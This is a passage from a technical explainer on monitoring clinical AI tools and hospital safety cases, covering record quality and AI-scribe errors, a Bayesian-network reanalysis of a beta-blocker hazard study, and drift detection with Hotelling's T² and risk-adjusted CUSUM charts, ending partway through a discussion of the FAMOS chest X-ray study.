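A field's meaning can change, or may never have matched its name. In a Cincinnati database, each alert had a field called "Shown_to_User" that held a setting for whether the system should display the alert. An analyst would naturally assume that it recorded whether anyone had seen the alert, but when the team triggered alerts in a test copy of the system, the field never changed. Earlier analyses that used the field may have been wrong, and analysts could not have detected the error from the data alone.

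The same team found that when someone modified a medication order, the new value overwrote the old one in the reporting database. A live feed would have captured the original dose, but a report run a month later would show only the new one. The two sources would disagree, though each would look correct by itself.

Medical definitions change too. The Sepsis-3 definition dates from 2016, and *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* notes that estimates of how common and how deadly sepsis is vary with the method used to define it. A graph that spans a change of definition can show a jump even if nothing about the patients has changed.

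Hospitals delete some data after a set period. If the imaginary hospital keeps the tool's detailed logs for 90 days and a doctor reports missing alerts in the fifth month, nobody can check whether the problem began with the upgrade in the first month, because those logs are gone.

### Records that AI helps to write

Until recently, an analyst could assume that a person had written the clinical note. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how AI scribes (also called ambient voice tools) now draft notes. Other AI tools read the record and suggest diagnosis codes to human coders, and newer ones may assign the codes themselves. A mistake in a note can therefore become a code, and an analyst who finds the same diagnosis in both places may think that two sources confirm it.

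Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and then two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, tried to refute each error that seemed important. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation, the clinician withdrew a treatment, but two products recorded it as given. A monitor that searches notes to check whether a doctor examined the patient after an alert could therefore count an examination that never took place.

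The 31.3% figure calls for caution because no real patients took part and the researchers examined drafts that no clinician had corrected. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were, with the share of sampled notes containing an error ranging from 28% to 97%. Clinicians who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33, so the errors are real even if their frequency is uncertain. Hospitals may be unable to repeat the check on their own notes because, as GAO warns, some scribes may not keep the recording or transcript.

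Errors can also pass from one AI tool to another. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted a possible diagnosis that the record did not support into the notes of intensive-care patients, then had a second language model summarise each stay. The diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. The summaries that repeated the diagnosis almost always presented it as a possibility rather than as fact. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought only 14 of the insertions were unsupported, so these rates are approximate.

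Retraining a model on such records also risks losing clinical findings from its output. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained each generation of a model only on reports that the previous generation had written. By the fourth generation, fractures and lung nodules had disappeared from a sample of generated radiology reports. This is a worst case, since real hospitals keep adding human-written records. In the study, mixing in real data with some filtering preserved much of the variety.

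AI scribes may already be changing billing data. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examines visits at six US health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. According to the finance association HFMA, the analysis covered 2018 to 2024 and found a shift towards codes for more complex visits at all six, to differing degrees. The scribes may be documenting the work more fully, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean overbilling, as Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* notes. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), which presents the hospitals' side of the dispute, also points to changes in the coding systems.

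A monitor is affected whichever explanation is right. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a sepsis alert received a sepsis code before the hospital introduced a scribe, and 26 did afterward. The tool's positive predictive value seems to have risen from 20% to 26%, although its alerts may be no better.

### When operational data can support a claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring without supporting a claim about how well a system performs. Their case study is automated driving. Companies that tested driverless cars in California had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving. The companies used different cars and routes, so a lower disengagement rate did not show that a car was safer. US crash reports are limited in another way because they leave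 out the distance driven.

They identify five ways data can fail to match a claim. The right-hand column gives examples from the imaginary hospital.

| Mismatch | Problem | Example with the sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The recorded event is not what the claim is about | Nurses dismiss fewer alerts, and managers conclude that the alerts are more accurate |
| Exposure | The count lacks a suitable denominator | Missed cases fall from 12 to 6 a month while the number of patients halves |
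| Domain | The data come from a different setting | Managers use results from adult wards to support use in the maternity unit |
| Capture | Places or periods differ in what they record | One ward reports bad alerts in writing, another telephones the IT desk |
| Governance | Whoever controls the data has an interest in the answer | The supplier decides which alerts count as false |

Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators start with the claim and then specify the evidence it needs, instead of starting with the data they have. They have not tested the idea, and they leave open how well it carries over from driving, but it fits safety cases well because a safety case already starts with a claim. Raising a concern can also require less evidence than dismissing one. An unexplained doubling of alerts justifies a visit to the ward even if nobody is sure of the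 denominator, but a claim that missing alerts are rare requires a reliable denominator and a reliable way to find the missing alerts.

### Checks that reduce these errors

Linking sources is often the easiest check. The hospital can compare its hourly list of patients with the tool's log to find anyone without a score, or compare nurses' entries with pump logs. But the sources must be independent, so a code that software took from an AI-written note can't be used to confirm that note.

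Reading a sample of case notes catches errors that linked databases share. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a simple database analysis of pneumonia patients with a trusted reference. Its results were close to the reference overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate. Manual review found errors in which patients the analysis included and in how it described them.

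If 4.1% of patients have sepsis but coders record it in only 1.0%, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen records of patients without a sepsis code will find about three cases. Reviewers will find more by concentrating on patients who had both blood cultures and antibiotics. They should still read some records at random, because this selection method also misses patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis.

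The hospital should also keep a dated record of changes to software, laboratory equipment, forms and coding rules, including the day each ward began using an AI scribe. Analysts can then check any jump in the data against this record before attributing it to the tool. Stummer proposes software that would track changes in medical terminology automatically, but nobody has yet evaluated it in use. A shared spreadsheet would be enough at first, provided that the IT department, the laboratory and the billing office all fill it in.

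The hospital should store the inputs exactly as the tool received them, with the time and the software version, because later corrections may overwrite the originals. It has to arrange this and agree on how long to keep these logs before the tool goes live.

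## Comparing the safety analysis with what the records show

A hospital that knows the weaknesses of its records can use those records to check its hazard log. Jia and colleagues tried this in their beta-blocker study, posted in January 2021. They used machine learning for the analysis, but the care they examined involved no machine-learning tool. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), also describes the study but leaves out one of its analyses.

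Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Operations that open the chest can set off atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Patients who took beta-blockers before such an operation should normally continue afterwards, because stopping raises the risk of atrial fibrillation. This is difficult after an oesophagectomy, the removal of the food pipe, because the patient cannot swallow tablets, especially in the first week. Some patients can take the drug through a feeding tube. The others need an injection or infusion, but bisoprolol, a common beta-blocker, has no intravenous form. The doctor must then choose a less familiar drug, which the ward may not have in stock, and work out an equivalent dose.

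### Five hazards

The researchers combined several published guidelines into one pathway and drew a flowchart of the decisions that the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse make. They then applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a software version of a method from the chemical industry. SHARD supplies the five prompts, or guidewords, described earlier: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For each guideword, the analysts ask what the deviation would look like, whether it could happen, what would cause it and who might catch it. They start at the last step, the nurse giving the drug, and work back through dispensing to prescribing.

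| Guideword | Hazard | One possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no beta-blocker | The pharmacy dispenses a form the patient cannot take | Atrial fibrillation |
| Commission | The patient receives an unnecessary beta-blocker | A nurse on a busy ward gives it to the wrong patient | Bad interaction with other drugs or illnesses |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong beta-blocker | Someone makes an unsuitable substitution | Bad interaction with other drugs or illnesses |
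| Incorrect | The dose is too low | The doctor miscalculates the equivalent dose | Atrial fibrillation |
| Incorrect | The dose is too high | The doctor prescribes two forms to give the nurse a choice, and the patient receives both | Low blood pressure |

The researchers listed no separate hazards for "early" and "late" because they judged that any harm from bad timing would appear as too much or too little of the drug.

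They followed up only the first hazard, the missed beta-blocker. The safety analysis gave it five groups of causes:

- The patient has low blood pressure, perhaps because of an epidural (pain relief through a thin tube near the spinal cord), and the nurse decides to withhold the drug.
- The doctor prescribes, or the pharmacy dispenses, a form that the patient cannot take.
- Nobody prescribes or dispenses a beta-blocker at all.
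- The ward is short of staff and misses doses.
- The infusion pump or other intravenous equipment fails.

Withholding a beta-blocker is sometimes right, because the drug can worsen low blood pressure. A count of missed doses therefore includes some good decisions, as the count of untreated low blood pressure did in the AI Clinician study.

### Six variables

The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Jia describes how the researchers turned the first hazard into six variables and found 7,202 relevant encounters.

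| Variable | How the researchers defined it |
|---|---|
| Chest surgery | Procedure codes sorted into "not", "might be" and "definitely" |
| Beta-blocker before surgery | Any recorded use in hospital before the operation |
| Beta-blocker after surgery | Recorded use within 24 hours of the operation |
| Low blood pressure | First reading after 6 am on the following day below 100 mmHg |
| Epidural | An epidural catheter in place |
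| Atrial fibrillation | A diagnosis code beginning with 427 |

The "might be" group exists because surgeons can do some operations in more than one way. The code for stitching an oesophageal wound, for example, covers access through either the chest or the abdomen.

The safety analysis used oesophagectomy as its example, but the researchers included records from all chest surgery to have enough data. Patients recovering from lung operations can usually swallow tablets, so the form of the drug is seldom a problem for them. The safety analysis was also based on published guidelines, while the records came from one hospital in Boston. If the two disagree, the experts may have been wrong about how care works, or the Boston hospital may have worked differently.

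The database had usable data on low blood pressure and epidurals but not on staffing or pump failures, so the researchers could test only the first of the five groups of causes.

### How software learns a network

The researchers used the six variables to learn a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a point and links join variables that depend on each other statistically. Each variable has a table of probabilities for each combination of values of its "parents", the variables whose links point to it.

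Jia chose this method because people can read the result and it can separate direct from indirect dependence. Suppose epidurals lower blood pressure, and nurses withhold beta-blockers only when blood pressure is low. Patients with epidurals will then miss more doses, but among patients with the same blood pressure, an epidural will make no difference. The network should link epidurals to low blood pressure and low blood pressure to missed doses, with no direct link between epidurals and missed doses. An analyst can compare this network with the causes the experts listed.

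*Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Scutari, 2017) divides learning a Bayesian network into two steps. Structure learning chooses the links between variables, and parameter learning then fills in the probabilities. Six variables allow 3,781,503 structures. The York group used a greedy search, which makes small changes to the structure, keeps those that raise a score, and stops when no small change raises the score further. This is fast, but it can stop before reaching the best structure.

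The score was BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform), which measures how probable the data are under a given structure, averaged over all the values the probability tables could have. The averaging penalises unnecessary links, because each new link adds probabilities that the data must support.

To calculate the average, the analyst needs a starting belief. BDeu expresses it as a number of imaginary patients spread evenly over every combination of values. This number is the equivalent sample size, written α. For one variable, the score is

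∏ⱼ { Γ(α/q) / Γ(α/q + Nⱼ) × ∏ₖ Γ(α/(qr) + Nⱼₖ) / Γ(α/(qr)) }

Here *r* is the number of values the variable can take and *q* is the number of combinations of its parents' values. Nⱼ is the number of real patients with combination *j*, and Nⱼₖ is the number of those who also have value *k*. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, so Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for positive whole numbers. The network's score is the product of its variables' scores.

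In an invented example, 2 of 10 patients with low blood pressure receive a beta-blocker, compared with 7 of 10 patients with normal blood pressure. The search must either link blood pressure to beta-blocker use or leave the two variables unlinked.

Let α = 4. With a link, each of the four combinations gets one of the four imaginary patients, and the score for the beta-blocker variable is (2! × 8!/11!) × (7! × 3!/11!), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Without a link, two imaginary patients receive the drug and two do not, and the score is 6 × 10! × 12!/23!, or about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. The score for blood pressure is the same either way. If the two structures were equally plausible beforehand, a link is now about 3.8 times as probable as no link.

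| Equivalent sample size | Probability of a link relative to no link |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |

With α = 0.1, the data from the same 20 patients count against the link. This example is tiny, but the problem also occurs in real data. Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, searched for the highest-scoring network in 20 public data sets while varying α. In one set, with nine variables and 1,484 records, they could get every possible number of links from 0 to 36. That required absurdly small and large values of α, but ordinary values also changed the number of links. In a breast cancer data set, values of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 produced 12, 13 and 14 links. Even in a set with 32,561 records, raising α from 2 to 16 increased the number of links from 28 to 33.

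*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) leaves the choice of α to the user, as no rule for it has been agreed. Jia reports that the beta-blocker network was "quite sensitive" to α and generally gained links as α rose. Scutari adds that the supposedly neutral starting belief can favour false links when many combinations of values never occur in the data. The six variables in the beta-blocker study have 96 possible combinations of values, and some, such as definite chest surgery with an epidural and earlier beta-blockers, were probably rare.

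A hospital using this method should therefore repeat the search with a range of settings and on random resamples of its patients, and report how often each link appears. A link that appears in nearly every run deserves more attention than one that appears only at a particular α. However, even a stable link does not establish what caused what, because networks whose arrows point in different directions can fit the same data equally well. Jia warns against reading the arrows as causes.

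### Low blood pressure and missed doses

The learnt network linked low blood pressure directly to whether a patient received a beta-blocker after surgery. For patients who had taken beta-blockers before definite chest surgery, the researchers used the network to estimate that 45% of those with normal blood pressure received one afterwards, compared with 24% of those with low blood pressure. This fits the experts' expectation that nurses withhold the drug when blood pressure is low. Jia suggests that hospitals may need stronger controls at this point.

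The same figures also suggest that low blood pressure was not the main reason for missed doses. By the network's estimates, 55 of every 100 such patients with normal blood pressure and 76 of every 100 with low blood pressure receive no beta-blocker within a day. In two groups of 100, that makes 131 patients without the drug. If patients with low blood pressure missed it only as often as the others, the total would still be 110. Most of the missed doses must therefore have another explanation, which could be one of the four groups of causes that the database could not test, a cause that nobody listed, or a deliberate decision to wait more than 24 hours.

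The timing of the variables adds some uncertainty. If an operation ends at 2 pm and a nurse gives a beta-blocker at 8 pm, the blood pressure reading after 6 am the next morning comes later than the decision it is supposed to explain. The drug may have lowered that reading. This would put some patients who received a beta-blocker into the low-pressure group, which would tend to hide the nurses' caution rather than create a false impression of it. The reading could also miss an evening fall in pressure that led a nurse to withhold the drug. An analyst with timed records could instead use the last reading before each dose was due.

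### The dispute about epidurals

The network contains a direct link between epidurals and whether patients received beta-blockers, but none between epidurals and low blood pressure. This surprised the researchers, who had expected epidurals to lead to low blood pressure and, through it, to missed doses.

The researchers first suspected the blood pressure variable. A patient on a vasopressor may have a normal reading only because the drug is holding the pressure up. They therefore counted patients on these infusions as having low blood pressure and reran the search, but the structure stayed the same. Jia gives two other explanations. An epidural may lower blood pressure too little to meet the definition, or the body may correct the fall before the morning reading. Or nurses who know a patient has an epidural may withhold the beta-blocker even when blood pressure is normal, because they fear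 the combined effect.

Jia and colleagues also used process mining, which reconstructs the order of events from time-stamped records. The software groups the entries by patient, sorts them by time and maps which events follow which, and how often. Jia points out that the network cannot show this order.

The researchers concluded that low blood pressure did cause missed doses but that epidurals did not cause the low blood pressure, so they dropped epidurals from the safety argument. The learnt network does not justify ruling out epidurals, because a single reading on the morning after surgery is a poor test of whether an epidural lowered the pressure the day before. A better test would count a fall in pressure at any time after the epidural.

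Even then, a drop in blood pressure after an epidural would not prove that the epidural caused it. Surgery, blood loss and other drugs also lower blood pressure, so analysts would have to compare these patients with others who had similar operations without an epidural.

More importantly, the network did link epidurals to missed beta-blockers. If nurses withhold the drug because of the epidural itself, epidurals are still a cause of the hazard, but by a different route from the one the experts described. The same pattern would appear if a ward rule barred giving the two together, or if patients with epidurals tended to have bigger operations and return to their usual drugs more slowly. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Jia recommends asking clinicians focused questions or observing their work. Until someone has done that, the hazard log should keep the original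 cause, mark it as disputed and add the direct link as a new possibility.

### Beta-blockers and atrial fibrillation

The network estimated that, among patients who had taken beta-blockers before definite chest surgery, 60% of those who received none afterwards had atrial fibrillation, compared with 49% of those who received them. Jia calls the difference an 11% absolute risk reduction and converts it into a number needed to treat of nine, meaning nine patients would have to receive the drug to prevent one case. Both terms imply that the beta-blocker caused the difference, but the study shows only an association.

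Doctors and nurses did not decide at random who would receive beta-blockers. Suppose that the drug had no effect, and that atrial fibrillation developed in 70% of unstable patients and 40% of stable ones. If two thirds of the patients without beta-blockers were unstable, 60% of that group would develop atrial fibrillation. If 30% of the patients with beta-blockers were unstable, 49% of that group would. The difference between the groups would be exactly the one in the study.

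The diagnosis codes are another weakness. MIMIC-III used the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in which 427 is the heading for all disturbances of heart rhythm (*2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 427*). AAPC's list includes atrial flutter, ventricular fibrillation and cardiac arrest under that heading, while atrial fibrillation has its own code, 427.31. If cases are identified by the heading alone, a patient whose heart stopped after surgery could be counted as having atrial fibrillation.

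This could create a false benefit, because staff are unlikely to give beta-blockers to patients in shock, who are also more likely to have a cardiac arrest. The difference would disappear if 11 of every 60 coded patients without beta-blockers had only another rhythm disturbance and none of those with beta-blockers did. That is an extreme case, but anyone with the data could check it by repeating the analysis with code 427.31 alone.

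The codes also lack a start date, so the researchers could not exclude patients who already had atrial fibrillation before the operation, some of whom may have been taking beta-blockers for it. Doctors use beta-blockers to treat atrial fibrillation as well as to prevent it. If a patient develops it six hours after surgery and receives a beta-blocker two hours later, the data show both the drug and the condition, as though the drug had failed. This error makes beta-blockers look less useful than they are, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 11 points.

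The thesis reports percentages without the number of patients in each group, so readers cannot judge how precise the difference is. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 25 percentage points with 100 patients in each group, and from about 4 to 18 with 400.

The researchers also tested how well the network predicted atrial fibrillation, using 80% of the encounters to estimate the probabilities and the remaining 20% for the test. The network identified 6% of the patients who had the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 98% of those who did not (its specificity). Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did slightly worse, with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 96%.

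The network's accuracy was 72%, about what a program that always predicted "no atrial fibrillation" would have achieved, because the three figures together imply that about 28% of the test patients had a code for the condition. The poor result does not refute the association, since a factor can raise the risk of a whole group without showing which members will fall ill. But it does mean that a hospital could not use this network to choose patients for extra monitoring.

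The recommendation to continue beta-blockers after surgery rests on clinical studies and guidelines that existed before the York analysis, so none of this is a reason to stop giving the drugs. The safety case should cite those studies and guidelines as its evidence.

### The revised safety argument

The researchers drew their safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation for safety cases. The top claim is about preventing atrial fibrillation with beta-blockers. Below it, the argument divides into prescribing, dispensing and administering, then into types of hazard, and finally into the controls for each cause. Jia develops only the branch for missed beta-blockers. One of its lowest claims is that the hospital controls cases where a nurse withholds the drug because of low blood pressure. The experts' analysis had mentioned epidurals here, but the revised claim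 does not.

Removing a cause from a safety case should require stronger evidence than adding one, because wrongly adding a cause wastes some staff effort on a control, while wrongly removing one may lead the hospital to give up a control that patients need. A search may find no link because none exists, or because of a poor definition, too few patients or the choice of α. Before removing the cause, the team should work out the smallest effect the search could have detected with the patients it had.

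Jia also proposes relearning the network after the hospital introduces a new control. If the control works, low blood pressure should have less influence on whether patients receive beta-blockers. But the influence would also shrink if nurses started giving beta-blockers to patients whose blood pressure was too low for the drugs, so unsafe care could look like an improvement on this measure.

A better control would require a doctor to review every withheld dose within a few hours and either order an alternative or record why the patient should wait. The hospital could then count missed doses that have no recorded decision. It should also count episodes of low blood pressure after a beta-blocker, since trying to reduce missed doses may increase these episodes.

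### Searching for causes that nobody listed

All six variables came from the experts' analysis. The search could contradict that analysis or show an unexpected link between two listed items, as it did with epidurals. But it could not show that the ward ran out of intravenous metoprolol at weekends, because the data had no column for the day of the week or the drug stock. To find unlisted causes, a hospital needs to search a wider set of variables than those in the safety analysis.

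Some of these are already in hospital systems, such as the ward, the hour, the feeding tube and the pump's error messages. Others are in staff rotas and pharmacy stock lists, which clinical databases seldom include. Jia calls for data on shift patterns and stress on the ward, and recognises that collecting it may concern staff. A hospital could reduce these concerns by recording the number of nurses on a shift instead of their names.

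A wider search also produces more coincidences. If analysts test 200 variables that are unrelated to missed doses at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear related by chance. They should therefore search one period of data and check the results in a later period or at another hospital. They should also use only information that existed when the nurse made the decision, because a note written the next day may explain a missed dose but may also describe its consequences.

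Process mining software cannot place a missed dose on its map, because the record contains no event or time for it. The analyst can create the missing event from the prescription, for instance "dose due at 8 am, none recorded by noon". The map can then show what usually happened before missed doses, such as a transfer between wards.

Even a large database contains only what someone thought to record, so it may omit some causes. The quickest way to find them is probably to read cases that the listed causes do not explain. In the beta-blocker study, these would be patients who missed the drug despite having normal blood pressure and no epidural. A pharmacist and a nurse could read 50 such records and talk to the staff involved. If a new cause, such as an empty drug cupboard, appeared in several cases, the hospital could start recording it and measure how often it occurred.

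### Later work and processes that include a tool

Jia acknowledges that the group did not try the method on a process that included a machine-learning tool. Later researchers have developed some of the method's elements separately. Ozturk (2026), another York thesis, combines SHARD with a safety case to guide the design of software that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, but this work takes place before release.

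*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) turns a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to produce a hazard, into a Bayesian network. Experts set the initial probabilities, and data from operation can refine them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses observed successes and failures to update the estimated reliability of a control. Both approaches can correct a probability that experts got wrong, but updating the numbers does not add a cause that is missing from the diagram. A hospital would still need a search like the York group's, with more variables.

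An appendix to Jia's thesis shows how the safety analysis could begin when a tool is involved. It applies SHARD to the pathway for Jia and colleagues' sepsis treatment system, starting with the nurse giving the vasopressor and working back through the doctor's decision, the tool's recommendation and the tool's processing to the patient data. For a sudden change in dose, the analysis lists 19 possible causes, only five of which relate to the tool. A monitor that covered only the tool could therefore miss most of these causes.

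SHARD treats the tool as a single step, because Jia found it practically impossible to follow individual flows through the thousands of connections in a large neural network. Analysts can still record the tool's inputs and outputs and what staff do next. For the imaginary hospital's sepsis score, they might start with these variables.

| Step | Variable | A possible cause of late treatment |
|---|---|---|
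| Data reach the tool | Whether the tool had a recent lactate result | A bedside analyser stores results where the tool cannot read them |
| The tool calculates a score | Software version, and whether it sent an alert | An update changes how the tool treats missing results |
| A nurse receives the alert | Minutes until someone opens it | The alert goes to a nurse who is off the ward |
| A clinician decides | Whether the clinician acted on or overrode the alert, and why | Frequent false alerts have led staff to dismiss true ones |
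| The patient receives treatment | Minutes from alert to first antibiotic dose | The ward has to wait for the pharmacy |

Hospitals need to define overrides carefully. With an alert, an override might mean that a clinician examined the patient and decided against treatment. An alert that nobody opened belongs in a separate category, because no one made a decision about it. With a dosing tool, the doctor may round the recommended dose slightly, so the hospital has to decide how large a change counts as an override.

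The tool's own rules can distort the search. If the sepsis score always sends an alert above its threshold, the combination "high score, no alert" never occurs. Scutari's work shows that such empty combinations can make BDeu add false links. The analyst should usually include only the score or only the alert, and check for missing alerts separately by counting high scores that have none. Records from before and after a software update also need separate analyses, because they describe two different tools.

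The number of variables must be small relative to the number of patients. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so even 7,202 encounters would average only about seven per combination. The hospital could examine one hazard at a time, starting with the causes in its log and adding a few variables the experts did not choose, such as the ward and the hour.

Suppose this search shows that antibiotics are more often late on the surgical wards between 2 pm and 4 pm, even when the tool has sent a correct alert. The hazard log lists missing data and false alerts, but nothing that explains a delay at that time of day. The safety team visits the wards on several afternoons and finds that the nurse in charge, who receives the alerts, is collecting patients from the operating theatres.

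## Watching inputs and outputs before outcomes are known

Confirming an outcome takes days for a sepsis score and can take months for a tool that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Until then, nobody can calculate the tool's accuracy, but the monitor can compare its inputs and outputs with those from an earlier period, track how often staff accept the outputs, or check the outputs against those of other models.

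How much inputs and outputs can reveal depends on what has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. Here, X stands for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X) | The chance of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y\|X) | A hospital uses a tool trained on older patients for younger ones |
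| Label shift | How common the outcome is, P(Y) | The typical inputs of patients with and without it, P(X\|Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common |
| Concept shift | The chance of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y\|X) | The mix of inputs, P(X) | New guidelines change which patients count as having the disease |

Before outcomes arrive, a monitor has data on X and on the tool's outputs but not on Y.

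### Comparing inputs with a reference period

The hospital first chooses a reference period, such as the first three months of use, when staff were checking the tool closely. The monitor records the usual range of each input and how often it is missing during that period, then compares each new week's data with those figures. The imaginary hospital's check on lactate results, where the share missing rose from 10% to 35%, works this way.

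The choice of reference period affects which changes the monitor detects. If the reference months were all in winter, an ordinary July may look abnormal. If the monitor compares each month only with the one before, a slow change may never be large enough to notice.

Checking inputs one at a time also misses unusual combinations. Hotelling's T² measures how far a record lies from the usual pattern, taking into account how the inputs vary together:

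T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here *x* is the list of the patient's values and *m* is the list of averages in the reference period. *S* is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each input and the extent to which each pair rises and falls together. For two inputs, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as their distances from the average in standard deviations and *r* as their correlation, the formula becomes

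T² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose pulse and temperature have a correlation of 0.6. A patient whose pulse and temperature are both two standard deviations above average has a T² of 5. If the pulse is two standard deviations above average and the temperature is two below, T² is 20. Each value is as unusual as before, but the combination is much rarer. The cause could be a badly placed thermometer or a very sick patient, so a high T² is a reason to check the record but doesn't prove an error.

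T² describes a single record. To detect drift, the monitor can track the share of records above a limit from week to week.

### Adding up small changes in the outputs

The simplest check on outputs is the share of patients the tool flags each week. Weekly percentages jump about, though, and a small but lasting change is easy to miss among them. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one patient to the next. The risk-adjusted version also allows for the fact that some patients are more likely to be flagged than others:

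S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

W_t = y ln(OR) − ln(1 − p + OR p)

For patient *t*, *y* is 1 if the tool's output is positive and 0 if it is negative. The expected chance of a positive output is *p*, which analysts estimate from the reference period using details such as the patient's age and sex. OR is the odds ratio the chart is designed to detect, so a chart with an OR of 2 is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output. W_t is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of this output if the odds had changed, divided by its probability if they had not.

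With *p* = 0.1 and OR = 2, the last term is ln(1.1), or about 0.095. A positive output therefore adds about 0.60 (0.693 − 0.095), and a negative one subtracts about 0.095. Here is an example with seven X-rays.

| X-ray | Tool's output | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | −0.095 | 0 |
| 2 | Positive | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Negative | −0.095 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Negative | −0.095 | 0.41 |
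| 5 | Positive | +0.60 | 1.01 |
| 6 | Positive | +0.60 | 1.60 |
| 7 | Negative | −0.095 | 1.51 |

The total never drops below zero, so a long quiet period cannot push it so low that a later alarm is delayed. Ignoring that floor, each X-ray lowers the total by about 0.026 on average if nothing has changed. If the odds have doubled, each X-ray raises it by about 0.031 on average, and the total takes roughly 100 X-rays to reach 3. Setting a higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection.

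The risk adjustment gives less weight to expected results. For a patient with a *p* of 0.5, a positive output adds only 0.29, while a negative one subtracts 0.41. A second chart, with an OR of 0.5, tests for a halving of the odds.

Statisticians developed the risk-adjusted chart for surgery, where *y* records whether the patient died. When *y* is a tool's output, an alarm means only that the tool is flagging more or fewer patients than expected, which may be appropriate.

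### The FAMOS study at two NHS sites

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried both methods, and a check on readers' behaviour, on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two large NHS trusts. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

The researchers simulated the deployment by running X-rays from before September 2024 (898 at the first site and 564 at the second) through both tools on the hospitals' own networks. Each site kept its images and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image entered the platform.

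The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that period had passed, so the results for inputs and outputs come from the first site alone.

| What the monitor checked | Site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with T² | 1 | 78 of 898 X-rays above the limit |
| Outputs of tool 1, with CUSUM | 1 | More reports of diffuse upper airspace opacity; fewer of aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta |
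| Outputs of tool 2, with CUSUM | 1 | More reports of a mass in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest |
| Readers' agreement with the tools | 1 | No trend over ten sessions |
| Readers' agreement with the tools | 2 | A rise over ten sessions |

To calculate T², the researchers converted each X-ray into numbers using RAD-DINO, a machine-learning model from Microsoft that formed part of the monitor, and condensed its output to 27 values per image. They set the limit for T² from the same X-rays, close to the level that a tenth of them would exceed, so the method was bound to flag nearly a tenth. The 8.7% it flagged therefore does not show how many X-rays were faulty.

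Luis and colleagues say 90% of the 78 flagged X-rays had real image-quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 of them, or 85%. In 43 the patient was badly positioned, 16 showed implants or medical devices, and 12 had image artefacts, with some X-rays in more than one group. Staff can correct a patient's position, but an X-ray showing a pacemaker may be perfectly good. The researchers had also selected the sample partly to include artefacts. The result would be more convincing if they had counted the same features in X-rays below the limit.

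The CUSUM results are hard to interpret because there were many charts. Each finding had one chart for an increase and one for a decrease, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two tools reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms, as many as the study recorded. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for this. The expected rates also accounted only for age and sex, so other differences between patients could have set off an alarm.

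Neither manufacturer updated its tool during the study, and the researchers did not introduce a fault to test whether it would show up on the charts. The study therefore shows that the platform can run inside a hospital, but not how reliably it would detect a real problem. The loss of the second site's data shows that deleting records too early is a practical risk.

### Why readers agree more often

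Four readers at each site, two for each tool, took part in ten sessions over three months. In each session a reader looked at 18 X-rays and accepted or rejected the tool's output. Accepting meant agreeing with every finding the tool reported, so readers had more reasons to reject the output of a tool that reported more findings.

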